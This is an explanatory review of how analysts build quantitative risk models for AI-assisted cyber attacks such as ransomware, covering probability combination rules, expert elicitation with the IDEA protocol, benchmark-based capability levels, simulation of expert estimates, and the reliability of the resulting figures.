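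Barrett et al. also leave out how defenders would respond to AI, because they think attackers will probably adopt it faster. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw a more general problem. Most current risk models capture one attack against one fixed set of defences, but real defenders adapt, sometimes during the attack. Analysts could build these reactions into the risk model, which would require estimating many more quantities, or they could keep the model simple and update it often.

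### AND, OR and CHOICE

Murray and colleagues combine steps according to three rules. Suppose an attacker has two methods, which work with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4:

- AND applies if the attacker needs both. The probabilities multiply, giving 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.
- OR applies if either method is enough and the attacker can try both. The attacker fails only if both methods fail, so the probability of success is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58.
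- CHOICE applies if either method is enough but using one rules out the other, for example because a second attempt would risk exposure. If attackers choose each method half the time, the probability is the average, 0.35.

The same rules apply to whole routes. If the attacker can try several independent routes, the OR rule gives the probability that at least one works. If two routes share a step, the analysts calculate that step's probability separately, because a failure there would block both routes.

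None of these rules accounts for methods the analysts haven't thought of. Risk analysts normally deal with this by adding a *leak term*, a probability that stands for everything left out. With a leak term of 0.1, the OR example becomes 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.62. Murray and colleagues set all their leak terms to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they haven't included every path to success.

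This may do little harm for a step that the analysts haven't divided, because an expert who estimates the chance of "initial access" as a whole can take unlisted methods into account. It matters more under the AND rule, where failing at one step counts as failing altogether. In the ransomware example, criminals who steal a company's data but can't encrypt it cause no damage in the risk model. Yet Barrett et al. mention a well-known gang that has increasingly given up encryption and extorts money with stolen data alone. A leak term could represent such cases, but the analysts would have to guess its size, and it wouldn't account for a scenario missing from the list of nine.

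### How much detail is useful?

Murray and colleagues see several advantages in dividing a scenario into small steps. Experts are less accurate when they estimate the success of a whole attack, because they must weigh many things at once. Smaller steps are easier to judge and show where attackers get stuck, which helps defenders decide where to spend money. They are also easier to match with tests of AI models, since most benchmarks measure fairly narrow skills.

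But Murray and colleagues also recognise that more detail can make an estimate worse. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on everything they know, including routes they wouldn't think to list. Suppose there are three independent routes, each with a 0.2 probability of success. The true chance of getting in is about 0.49, and an expert who knows how such attacks usually turn out might give a similar figure. If the analysts have thought of only two of the routes and ask about each separately, the OR rule gives 0.36, even if both estimates are exactly right.

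Experts may also have different attacks in mind when they answer narrow questions. One might imagine a quick attack that makes no effort to hide, and another a slow, stealthy one. Their combined answers could describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Errors can also build up over several steps. If experts estimate every step 10% too low, the result is 27% too low for three steps and 69% too low for eleven. A shared bias like this would not partly cancel out as random errors would.

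Workshop participants doubted that the available data justifies very detailed risk models. Jackson and colleagues warn that the results can look precise but depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Simpler risk models might give more stable results, and some participants suggested combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude right. The ransomware example somewhat supports these doubts, since the analysts had attached a warning about weak source material to all three of the estimates they later disproved.

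Barrett et al. largely avoid the worst of this by staying at the level of tactics. Dividing a step further seems most worthwhile where AI would help with one part much more than another and a good test exists for that part. Otherwise, it is probably more honest to ask a broader question and give a wide range for the answer.

### When are the steps independent?

The probabilities of the steps can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the attacker having succeeded so far. In the invented example with three steps, the 0.5 should mean that half of the attempts *that pass the first step* also pass the second. Barrett et al. ask their experts to estimate each tactic on the assumption that the previous one has succeeded.

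The probability of a later step is hard to estimate because it should cover only the attackers who passed the earlier steps. In a simple example, half of all companies have weak defences and half have strong ones. Attackers pass each of two steps with a probability of 0.8 at a weak company and 0.2 at a strong one, so the average for each step is 0.5. But most attackers who pass the first step are inside weak companies, so their chance of passing the second is 0.68, and the probability of passing both steps is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. An expert who answers 0.5 for the second step will underestimate the probability of the attack as 0.25.

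Another problem is that a change in one of the four factors may affect another. If attacks succeed more often, more people will probably want to try them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this connection. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence. They consider this assumption "rarely justified" because the capabilities of AI models tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

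Suppose analysts think AI is equally likely to triple the number of attempts or leave it unchanged, and equally likely to triple the probability of success or leave that unchanged. If the two are independent, there is a one in four chance that damage rises ninefold, and the average increase is fourfold. If the same improvement in AI drives both, they triple together or not at all, so the chance of a ninefold increase is one in two and the average increase is fivefold. Assuming independence in that case would understate both the expected damage and the chance of the worst outcome.

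Barrett et al. reduce the problem by asking for estimates at a given benchmark score, which fixes part of the common cause. When they combine the estimates by simulation, they also keep each expert's answers together, so a pessimist's high estimates are used with each other.

Modelling every connection would take a lot of work. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations, but the ten that experts had to estimate in the ransomware example have 45. Jackson and colleagues discuss an alternative proposal, a Bayesian network built to show whether a risk crosses a threshold. It can represent such connections directly, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no event that depends on three others requires 8 probabilities, one for each combination, and an event that depends on ten requires 1,024. Jackson and colleagues point out that the extra quantities may be so uncertain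 that adding them defeats the purpose, which they consider a strong practical argument for using fewer parameters.

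## How do expert panels put numbers on the steps?

Once analysts have a baseline, they need to know how each number in the risk model would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability. There is almost no data on this, so SaferAI shows experts tasks from a benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI models) and asks what would happen at each step of the attack if the attackers had a model that could solve those tasks.

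### Choosing a benchmark

Murray and colleagues considered evidence other than benchmarks. Reports of real AI incidents are still too scarce to rely on. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, are more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and soon out of date because each covers a particular model. Benchmarks, by contrast, are cheap enough to run on every new model, and anyone can run them.

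They use a benchmark only if the best models still score well below the maximum, other researchers take it seriously, and its tasks resemble something the attackers do in the risk model. They also want a modest number of realistic tasks that analysts can rank by difficulty, to keep the estimation simple. They rule out benchmarks graded by another AI system, since changing the grader would make old scores meaningless.

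Barrett et al. looked at 24 cyber security benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, and the AI model has to detect, exploit or repair each flaw. Barrett et al. assign one benchmark to each factor in the risk model, generally Cybench for steps that need cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems.

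Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, although two of the nine scenarios rely on phishing. For the phishing steps, the experts have to guess how persuasive a model is from how well it hacks, which is a large extrapolation. Barrett et al. acknowledge this gap.

The condition about high scores is also hard to meet for long. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. By autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half. Once a model can solve every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a more capable one, and the experts' estimates don't cover abilities beyond those needed for the hardest task.

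### From forty tasks to five levels

The analysts next ranked the tasks by difficulty. Cybench measures difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed to solve each task. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so Barrett et al. had a language model rank its tasks in four ways. The model scored each task for difficulty, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. They merged the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. As a check, a cyber security expert independently ranked some of the tasks.

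The analysts pick about five tasks at regular intervals from the ordered list. If two test much the same skill, the analysts swap one for a neighbour on the list. Each task represents a level of capability. For each level, the experts answer a question like this: if this is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to succeed at this step? "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. Full access means that the model's safeguards have failed or been removed, so the answers describe the risk without those safeguards.

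Murray and colleagues tell the experts to ask what else a model that can do a given task could probably do, and which of the target's defences would still work against it, rather than dwell on whether attackers would ever need to do that exact task. For the number of actors and attempts, the experts should consider whether AI would attract less skilled criminals or speed up existing ones.

Suppose an expert's answers for the five levels are 30%, 32%, 40%, 55% and 60%. If the hardest task a new model can solve lies halfway between the third and fourth levels, analysts can interpolate a probability of about 48% without reconvening the panel. This is the main attraction of the mapping. The mapping assumes that a model that solves one task can also solve all the easier ones, but real models don't always do so, and some tasks are hard only because they are tedious or require obscure knowledge.

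### The four stages of the IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects experts' answers with the IDEA protocol (*investigate*, *discuss*, *estimate* and *aggregate*). According to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues' *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, it began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later refined it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

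In the first stage, each expert works alone. SaferAI sends the experts the full risk model, the benchmark tasks and background material such as past incidents, and they return their estimates with written reasons. Hemming and colleagues advise against sharing background information until after the first round, because experts tend to anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one. But a panel can hardly estimate a change from a baseline it hasn't seen, so some anchoring is probably unavoidable.

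In the second stage, SaferAI compiles the answers and brings the experts together to discuss the questions on which they differ most. A facilitator might ask what would have to happen for the highest estimate to be right. The discussion lets the experts share evidence and find out whether they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree. SaferAI summarises the group's view with the median, so that one extreme answer doesn't distort it.

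The experts then estimate everything again in private, and they may keep their original answers. In the last stage, SaferAI combines the second set of estimates mathematically.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect of discussion with a question about how many crown-of-thorns starfish live on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one who had answered so high, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A single example from the protocol's own guide is weak evidence that discussion usually helps, but it does show the kind of mistake that simply averaging the first-round answers would have left in.

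### Four answers to every question

Each estimate consists of four numbers, which the expert gives in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two

The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. Experts who start with a best guess may stay close to it when they choose the limits. Asking for the extremes first should make them think about evidence on both sides. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as "between 0% and 100%". The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which experts rarely believe.

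The fourth answer also lets analysts compare ranges from experts with different levels of confidence. Suppose an expert gives a range of 30% to 60%, a best guess of 40% and a confidence of 60%. To show the group a 90% range, Hemming and colleagues multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 40 − (10 × 1.5) = 25%, and the upper limit becomes 40 + (20 × 1.5) = 70%. If the expert disagrees with the new range, they can correct it in the second round.

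The evidence for the four-part question format is mixed. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists in three studies. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-part question did better than one that fixed the confidence level in advance.

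Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested the order of the questions separately. In three online experiments with 550 people, it made little difference whether the best guess came first or last. Asking for it last significantly improved accuracy in only one of nine comparisons, and in either order the 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. The participants were members of the public, so experts might respond differently. The experiments also did not test the other part of the format, letting people state their own confidence, which earlier studies support. Together, the results suggest that the four-part question helps somewhat, but that analysts should expect the truth to fall outside experts' ranges more often than the experts think.

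Hemming and colleagues use the four-part format mostly for quantities. For the probability of a single event, they drop the fourth part because people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. SaferAI asks for all four parts for probabilities too. This is defensible because its probabilities are success rates over many attacks, and a success rate has a true value that an expert can be unsure about. An expert who is certain that half of all attempts succeed should therefore give a very narrow range around 50%, even though nobody can predict how any one attempt will end.

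### Training and cost

Cyber security experts may have little practice in stating probabilities. Murray and colleagues give them advice on forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as tomorrow's weather or a stock price. Such practice can teach people to widen their ranges, but it doesn't show that they know anything about how AI will affect ransomware.

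SaferAI also brings in superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to run the discussion and probe the experts' reasons. An expert might say that a model's skill at finding software flaws will double the number of successful attacks. A good forecaster would ask how many attacks now fail because the criminals can't find a flaw.

This process takes a lot of time. For the ransomware attack on a smaller company, the experts had to estimate ten factors at five levels each. Each of the two rounds therefore required 50 estimates, or 200 numbers with written reasons. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so each round would take about three days. SaferAI lets the experts work remotely over a longer period, and Murray and colleagues put the total at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Barrett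 et al. approached 43 experts and recruited nine. They ran a human panel for only one of their nine scenarios and tried using language models as simulated experts for the rest.

To save time, SaferAI doesn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. AI could raise the success rate of such a step by at most about 18%, from 85% to 100%. But these omissions can add up. If an attack includes four steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An AI system that made all four certain to succeed would raise the expected damage by about 52%, and the risk model would not include that increase.

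### From answers to a distribution

Barrett et al. turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each possible value. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which can lean to either side but never goes below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use the PERT distribution. This is a Beta distribution stretched between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, with its peak at the best guess *m*. Its mean is:

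(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

A computer adjusts the limits until the curve fits the expert's range and stated confidence. If the best guess is 100 attempts a year and the fitted limits are 50 and 450, the mean is (50 + 4 × 100 + 450) / 6 = 150. Multiplying the best guesses together would therefore underestimate the damage whenever the experts considered high values more plausible than equally distant low ones.

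Hemming and colleagues caution that the protocol was not designed to produce a full distribution on its own, partly because it doesn't define "best guess". Barrett et al. treat the best guess as the most likely value and cite research that people naturally report that value. If an expert in the example meant instead that the average was 100 attempts, the calculation would use an average of 150.

The final step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which combines uncertain numbers by drawing them at random many times. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the annual damage. The results of all the runs form the distribution of the risk, from which analysts can read estimates such as a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

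In an invented example, two experts disagree about a two-step attack that criminals attempt 100 times a year. Each success causes $1 million in damage. Ana thinks that if the criminals use a certain AI model, the steps will succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 6 successes and $6 million in damage a year. Ben thinks the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, which gives 42 successes and $42 million. Both allow for some error, so Ana's runs mostly fall between $4 million and $8 million and Ben's between $35 million and $50 million.

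The combined distribution has two peaks, one around each expert's view, and almost nothing in between. Its mean is $24 million, a figure that both experts consider very unlikely. If a company will accept at most $25 million in damage a year, the mean falls just within the limit, but half of the runs exceed that limit, so the company would make a serious mistake if it looked only at the mean.

Other ways of combining the answers would hide the disagreement:

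- If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, a quarter of the runs would combine Ana's first step with Ben's second (around $14 million) and another quarter would do the reverse (around $18 million). The gap would partly fill up with results that neither expert believes in, and the mean would drop to $20 million.
- Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits, because it is quick and easy to explain. Applied to the two experts' damage figures, that would give a best guess of $24 million and a range of about $20 million to $29 million, which looks like a confident consensus.

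Hemming and colleagues themselves report that in recent large tests their simple averaging did worse than combining fitted distributions, which is what SaferAI does.

Giving every expert an equal chance also has a drawback, because one extreme estimate can dominate the mean. If eight of nine experts expect $10 million in damage and the ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is $120 million, twelve times what the other eight expect. The ninth expert may be the only one who is right, but nothing in the simulation shows whether that is so.

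The simulation also leaves out random variation from year to year. Each run produces only the average damage implied by one set of beliefs. Murray and colleagues expect this omission to understate the total risk where a few rare attacks do most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such extreme events separately.

### The Cybench pilot

Real experts split much as Ana and Ben did when SaferAI first tried the approach. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The panel had to estimate how that rate would change if the group used a model whose hardest solvable task was one of five from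 Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest of these tasks and 5.5 hours to solve the hardest.

The two-hour workshop took place online. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to revise. They worked in two groups with the same information. Twenty people were invited and nine came, but two left halfway through. Two others had misunderstood the question, so the analysts removed their answers. That left five people's estimates for the hardest tasks.

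The experts thought models from early 2025 would raise the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. For the hardest task, the three remaining members of Group A gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in Group B both gave 38%.

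Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves very hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that competition exercises are self-contained, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Both arguments are reasonable, and a higher or lower Cybench score would not settle which is right. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't help much, and they recommend tests that are closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies.

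The discussions may have widened the split. In Group A, one expert raised an estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who were at 55% and 60%. In Group B, one expert wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the last task was to whether it resembled a real network. But after only one discussion, the groups' individual answers to the second task already differed, ranging from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25% to 30% in Group B. With so few people, nobody can tell how much of the split came from the discussions and how much from who happened to be in each group. If the discussions caused most of it, the five experts amount to little more than two independent opinions.

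Participants in the earlier study asked whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, how well defended the company was and how much time the criminals had. In the later study, SaferAI specified a success rate of nine in ten, described the scenarios in far more detail and gave the experts weeks to answer. Some participants in the earlier study also felt pushed to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The experts in the later study saw all five tasks at once, and Barrett et al. think this may also have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

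### What other methods do with disagreement

IDEA descends from the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*). In the classical version, the experts don't talk to each other and see only an anonymous summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes asking anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it.

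Disagreement usually shrinks as a result. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged markedly over the rounds in most cases. Anonymity protects the experts from a dominant colleague, but the procedure puts more pressure on experts with outlying estimates than on those near the middle, and a group can converge on a wrong answer. In the example with two experts, a classical Delphi panel might well have moved both towards $24 million without either of them learning anything new. IDEA lets experts argue directly and then keeps any remaining disagreement.

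Roger Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that each expert receives two scores, one for statistical accuracy (whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges as often as it should) and one for how informative the ranges are. Together the scores determine the expert's weight. If Ana earned a weight of 90% and Ben 10%, the mean damage in the example would fall from $24 million to $9.6 million.

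There is a good case for testing experts. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Hemming and colleagues warn that experience and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which favours performance weighting. Colson and Cooke note that a true test on new questions is rarely possible.

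Weighting can also remove too much disagreement. According to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), such methods often give all the weight to a very small minority of experts, in many cases just one. If that happened in a panel like the Cybench pilot, the result could exclude one group's whole argument because its members had done worse on a short test.

Analysts using IDEA can weight the final estimates by experts' test scores, if they have them, or weight every expert equally. SaferAI weights experts equally and uses its calibration exercises only for training. Test questions would add to a workload that already takes weeks, and good ones are hard to find. Questions about past ransomware statistics could test whether an expert understands ransomware, but not whether the expert can judge what a more capable AI model would change. Uplift studies could eventually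 supply better questions. Murray and colleagues want to record experts' predictions before such studies report results, and comparing the two would also show which experts were right.

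## What have the panels estimated, and how reliable are the estimates?

Barrett et al. had their nine human experts estimate AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The estimates for the other eight come from a language model simulating five different experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large.

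### Where the nine experts disagreed

Barrett et al. estimate that without AI, this kind of ransomware attack causes about $102 million in damage a year. This assumes 10 groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success and roughly $800,000 in damage per success. The experts expected AI to raise the total, and to raise it further as models solve harder tasks, but they disagreed about how much. They disagreed much more about quantities (the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage) than about the probabilities of the steps. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

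This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The experts estimated AI's effect on five steps of the attack, which succeed 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80% of the time without it. Even if AI made all five steps certain to succeed, attacks would succeed only about nine times as often. The number of criminal groups has no similar limit, so one expert can expect 20 groups and another 200, a tenfold difference on a single answer.

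In the discussion between the two rounds, some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because technical skill isn't the main barrier. Ransomware operators may demand a large deposit from a new affiliate, and victims take a threat more seriously if they know the name behind it. Others expected newcomers to manage without an operator, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts broadly accepted that AI could save attackers a lot of technical work, but were less sure that attackers would use the time saved to attempt more attacks, which might draw police attention.

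The chance that the victim pays was one of the most disputed probabilities. Some experts thought that a model good enough to solve the hardest tasks would also be more persuasive. Others replied that recent training methods can make a model much better at technical work without making it a better writer, and that many companies decide whether to pay as a matter of policy. This dispute has a limited effect on the total, and a disagreement over the number of groups can easily matter more. In the baseline, 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, and recovery costs average $650,000. If every victim paid and nothing else changed, the average damage would rise by less than half, from $815,000 to $1.2 million.

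The experts also expected the chance of success at some steps to jump suddenly as models improve. For initial access, they thought a model that could solve only the easier tasks would hardly help, whereas one that could exploit real software flaws might bring the chance of success close to 100%. They expected a similar jump at the step where the attackers encrypt the data. Analysts who estimate the chance of success by drawing a straight line between two capability levels could therefore be far wrong about a model near the jump.

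Barrett et al. summarise these arguments but don't compare the experts' estimates from the two rounds. It is therefore unclear whether discussion brought their estimates closer together, pushed them apart (as it may have in the Cybench pilot), or made little difference.

The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues has some reason to be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between range width and distance from the average. A value of 1 would mean that the expert was always less certain when further from the group, and 0 would mean no connection. The values ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. The correlations don't show who was right, because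 the whole group could be wrong.

At least one answer looks like a mistake. An expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor, which could reflect carelessness or a considered view that AI makes no difference to that factor.

When Barrett et al. combined the nine experts' answers, at least three-quarters of the simulation runs gave a lower figure for damage with AI than the mean. A minority of very high estimates pulls the mean up, so the mean on its own mostly reflects the answers of the most worried experts.

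### The nine scenarios

Barrett et al. calculated the damage in each scenario for attackers with the best AI models of October 2025, and again for attackers with a model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks in the study. They call the second level "saturated". With the 2025 models, the calculated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and at saturation it was significantly higher still.

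The largest estimated increase with the 2025 models was in the scenario where an amateur uses phishing to redirect an invoice. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI already helps people write personalised emails and gather information about their targets. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so this estimate is among the least connected to the benchmarks.

For the ransomware attack on a smaller company, the simulated experts' most likely values were as follows:

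| Factor | Without AI | Best models of October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution (running the attackers' code) | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encryption | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Each of these changes is modest, but multiplying the five probabilities gives a rough estimate of their combined effect. The chance of success rises by about 60% with the 2025 models and roughly doubles at saturation. The 90% ranges for the individual estimates are wide. At saturation, they run from 5 to 64 for the number of groups and from 25% to 92% for initial access. Every range in the last column includes the value without AI.

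In two scenarios, the ransomware attack on a large company and the theft of weapons designs by a leading state, the estimated damage fell when attackers used the 2025 models. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. This is hard to believe of a top state unit, which could stop using a tool that made its attacks less effective.

Barrett et al. identify a second cause, which has more to do with the calculation than with AI. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 100 and limits of 50 and 450, which gives a mean of 150. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but sets the limits at 80 and 120, the mean drops to 100. The estimated damage falls by a third, although nobody has said that AI makes the attackers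 less effective. The same thing happened to individual factors in other scenarios, where larger increases in other factors hid it, so some of the seven increases are probably too small as well. One cyber security expert checked all the simulated values for implausible estimates, but the two declines still appear in the results.

### Which factors and tactics matter most?

Barrett et al. use Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributing factors, to find out where the increases come from. Because the four factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own growth. For example, if AI doubles the number of groups and quadruples the chance of success, damage rises eightfold, which is three doublings. One doubling comes from the number of groups and two come from the chance of success, so their shares are one third and two thirds.

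No single factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the main driver, because the simulated experts thought the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. The factors' shares of the change don't measure its size, since they always add up to 100% (counting declines as positive), whether damage rises by 5% or tenfold.

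The same method gives a ranking of attack tactics. In their summary, Barrett et al. name execution, impact and initial access as the tactics that gain most from AI. Their detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. In the ransomware scenario, however, nobody estimated the effect of AI on any tactics except these five. The analysts held the others at their baseline values, mainly because attackers already succeed at them often. The ranking therefore depends partly on which questions they asked. It also varies between scenarios, and in some of them initial access became less likely to succeed. A company deciding which defences to pay for shouldn't rely much on the ranking.

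It is also unclear whether AI lets attackers move on to larger targets. In the two ransomware scenarios, more groups attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the two electricity scenarios, AI raised the number of attackers more for the large company than for the small one, but it raised the number of successful attacks less for the large company. The ransomware comparison is especially doubtful because the large-company scenario is one of the two with an implausible decline.

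Barrett et al. call all these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. But the problem with the ranges affects comparisons too, because it lowers some scenarios' estimates more than others.

### What a benchmark score stands for

The results for the 2025 models also depend on how the analysts turned a benchmark score into a capability level. Models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, although the mapping assumes they do. In the best BountyBench result that Barrett et al. knew of, OpenAI's o3 model, working as a coding agent, detected five flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in their list of 47 tasks ordered by difficulty.

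To convert this into a single level, they added up the five ranks, which gives 113. They then asked how many tasks, starting from the easiest, have ranks that add up to about the same total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. It also had three tries at each task, whereas the experts were told to assume that it would succeed more than nine times out of ten on the first 14 and fail on most of the rest. The experts' answers therefore apply to a rather different model from the real one.

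The human panel saw only five tasks from each benchmark, so the analysts had to match current AI to the nearest of those. For BountyBench they chose a task listed as number 13 in one place and number 16 in another. If 16 is right, the task is too hard under their own rule, and they should have chosen number 3. For Cybench they matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a task that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes, whereas the simulated experts' estimates use a task that took 43 minutes. The human and simulated results for "current" AI therefore refer to slightly different levels of capability.

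These scores are now more than a year old. By August 2026, OpenAI thought its next model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber security, so the estimates for saturated benchmarks are probably closer to today's situation than those for the 2025 models. The estimates for saturated benchmarks are also the highest the risk models can produce, however much more capable AI becomes.

Saturation can also lead to overestimates of how useful a model is to an attacker. Murray and colleagues note that a model may get a near-perfect score because its developer trained it on the benchmark's own tasks.

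SaferAI's researchers would have to replace a saturated benchmark under their own selection rules, and the experts would then have to redo their estimates for every factor. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe welcomed the move towards more open-ended tests, such as the "cyber ranges" of the UK's AI Security Institute, which are closer to real-world attacks. These tests might take longer to saturate, and experts would have to guess less about what success means outside the laboratory.

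### How could anyone check the estimates?

There is little evidence so far on whether the estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer with twelve numbers, three of them falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. They don't report what the reviewer thought of the nine genuine numbers. Someone who objected to all twelve would also have caught the three false ones, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer can spot errors or just tends to disagree. The test also covered only the baseline figures, for ordinary ransomware attacks, where errors are much easier to spot than in figures for attacks with an AI model that doesn't exist yet.

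Barrett et al. made one comparison with outside data. Their baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they believe carry out such attacks earned money at that rate, the total would be about $600 million. A firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the real total for 2024 at $813 million. The match suggests that this part of the baseline has about the right order of magnitude. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and the comparison tests neither the recovery costs that make up the rest nor the estimated effect of AI.

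Insurers can test a flood risk model against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the risk models. Even for ordinary cyber crime, databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI.

More data would not solve the whole problem. AI models and cyber crime are both changing quickly, so Murray and colleagues expect it to be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular level of AI capability. If ransomware losses don't rise, we can't tell from annual losses alone whether the experts were wrong, safeguards stopped attackers from using the best models, or companies improved their backups.

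Murray and colleagues hope that uplift studies, with predictions recorded in advance, will give a cleaner test. Such a study could test a single step of an attack under controlled conditions, but small effects would be hard to detect. The simulated experts predict that a model at saturation raises the success rate of lateral movement from 65% to 71%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 900 attempts with AI and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting that difference. For initial access, where the simulated experts predict a rise from 60% to 77%, researchers would need a little over 100 of each. Barrett et al. add that nobody can run a realistic study of a state's best hackers, and that a study can only test models that already exist.

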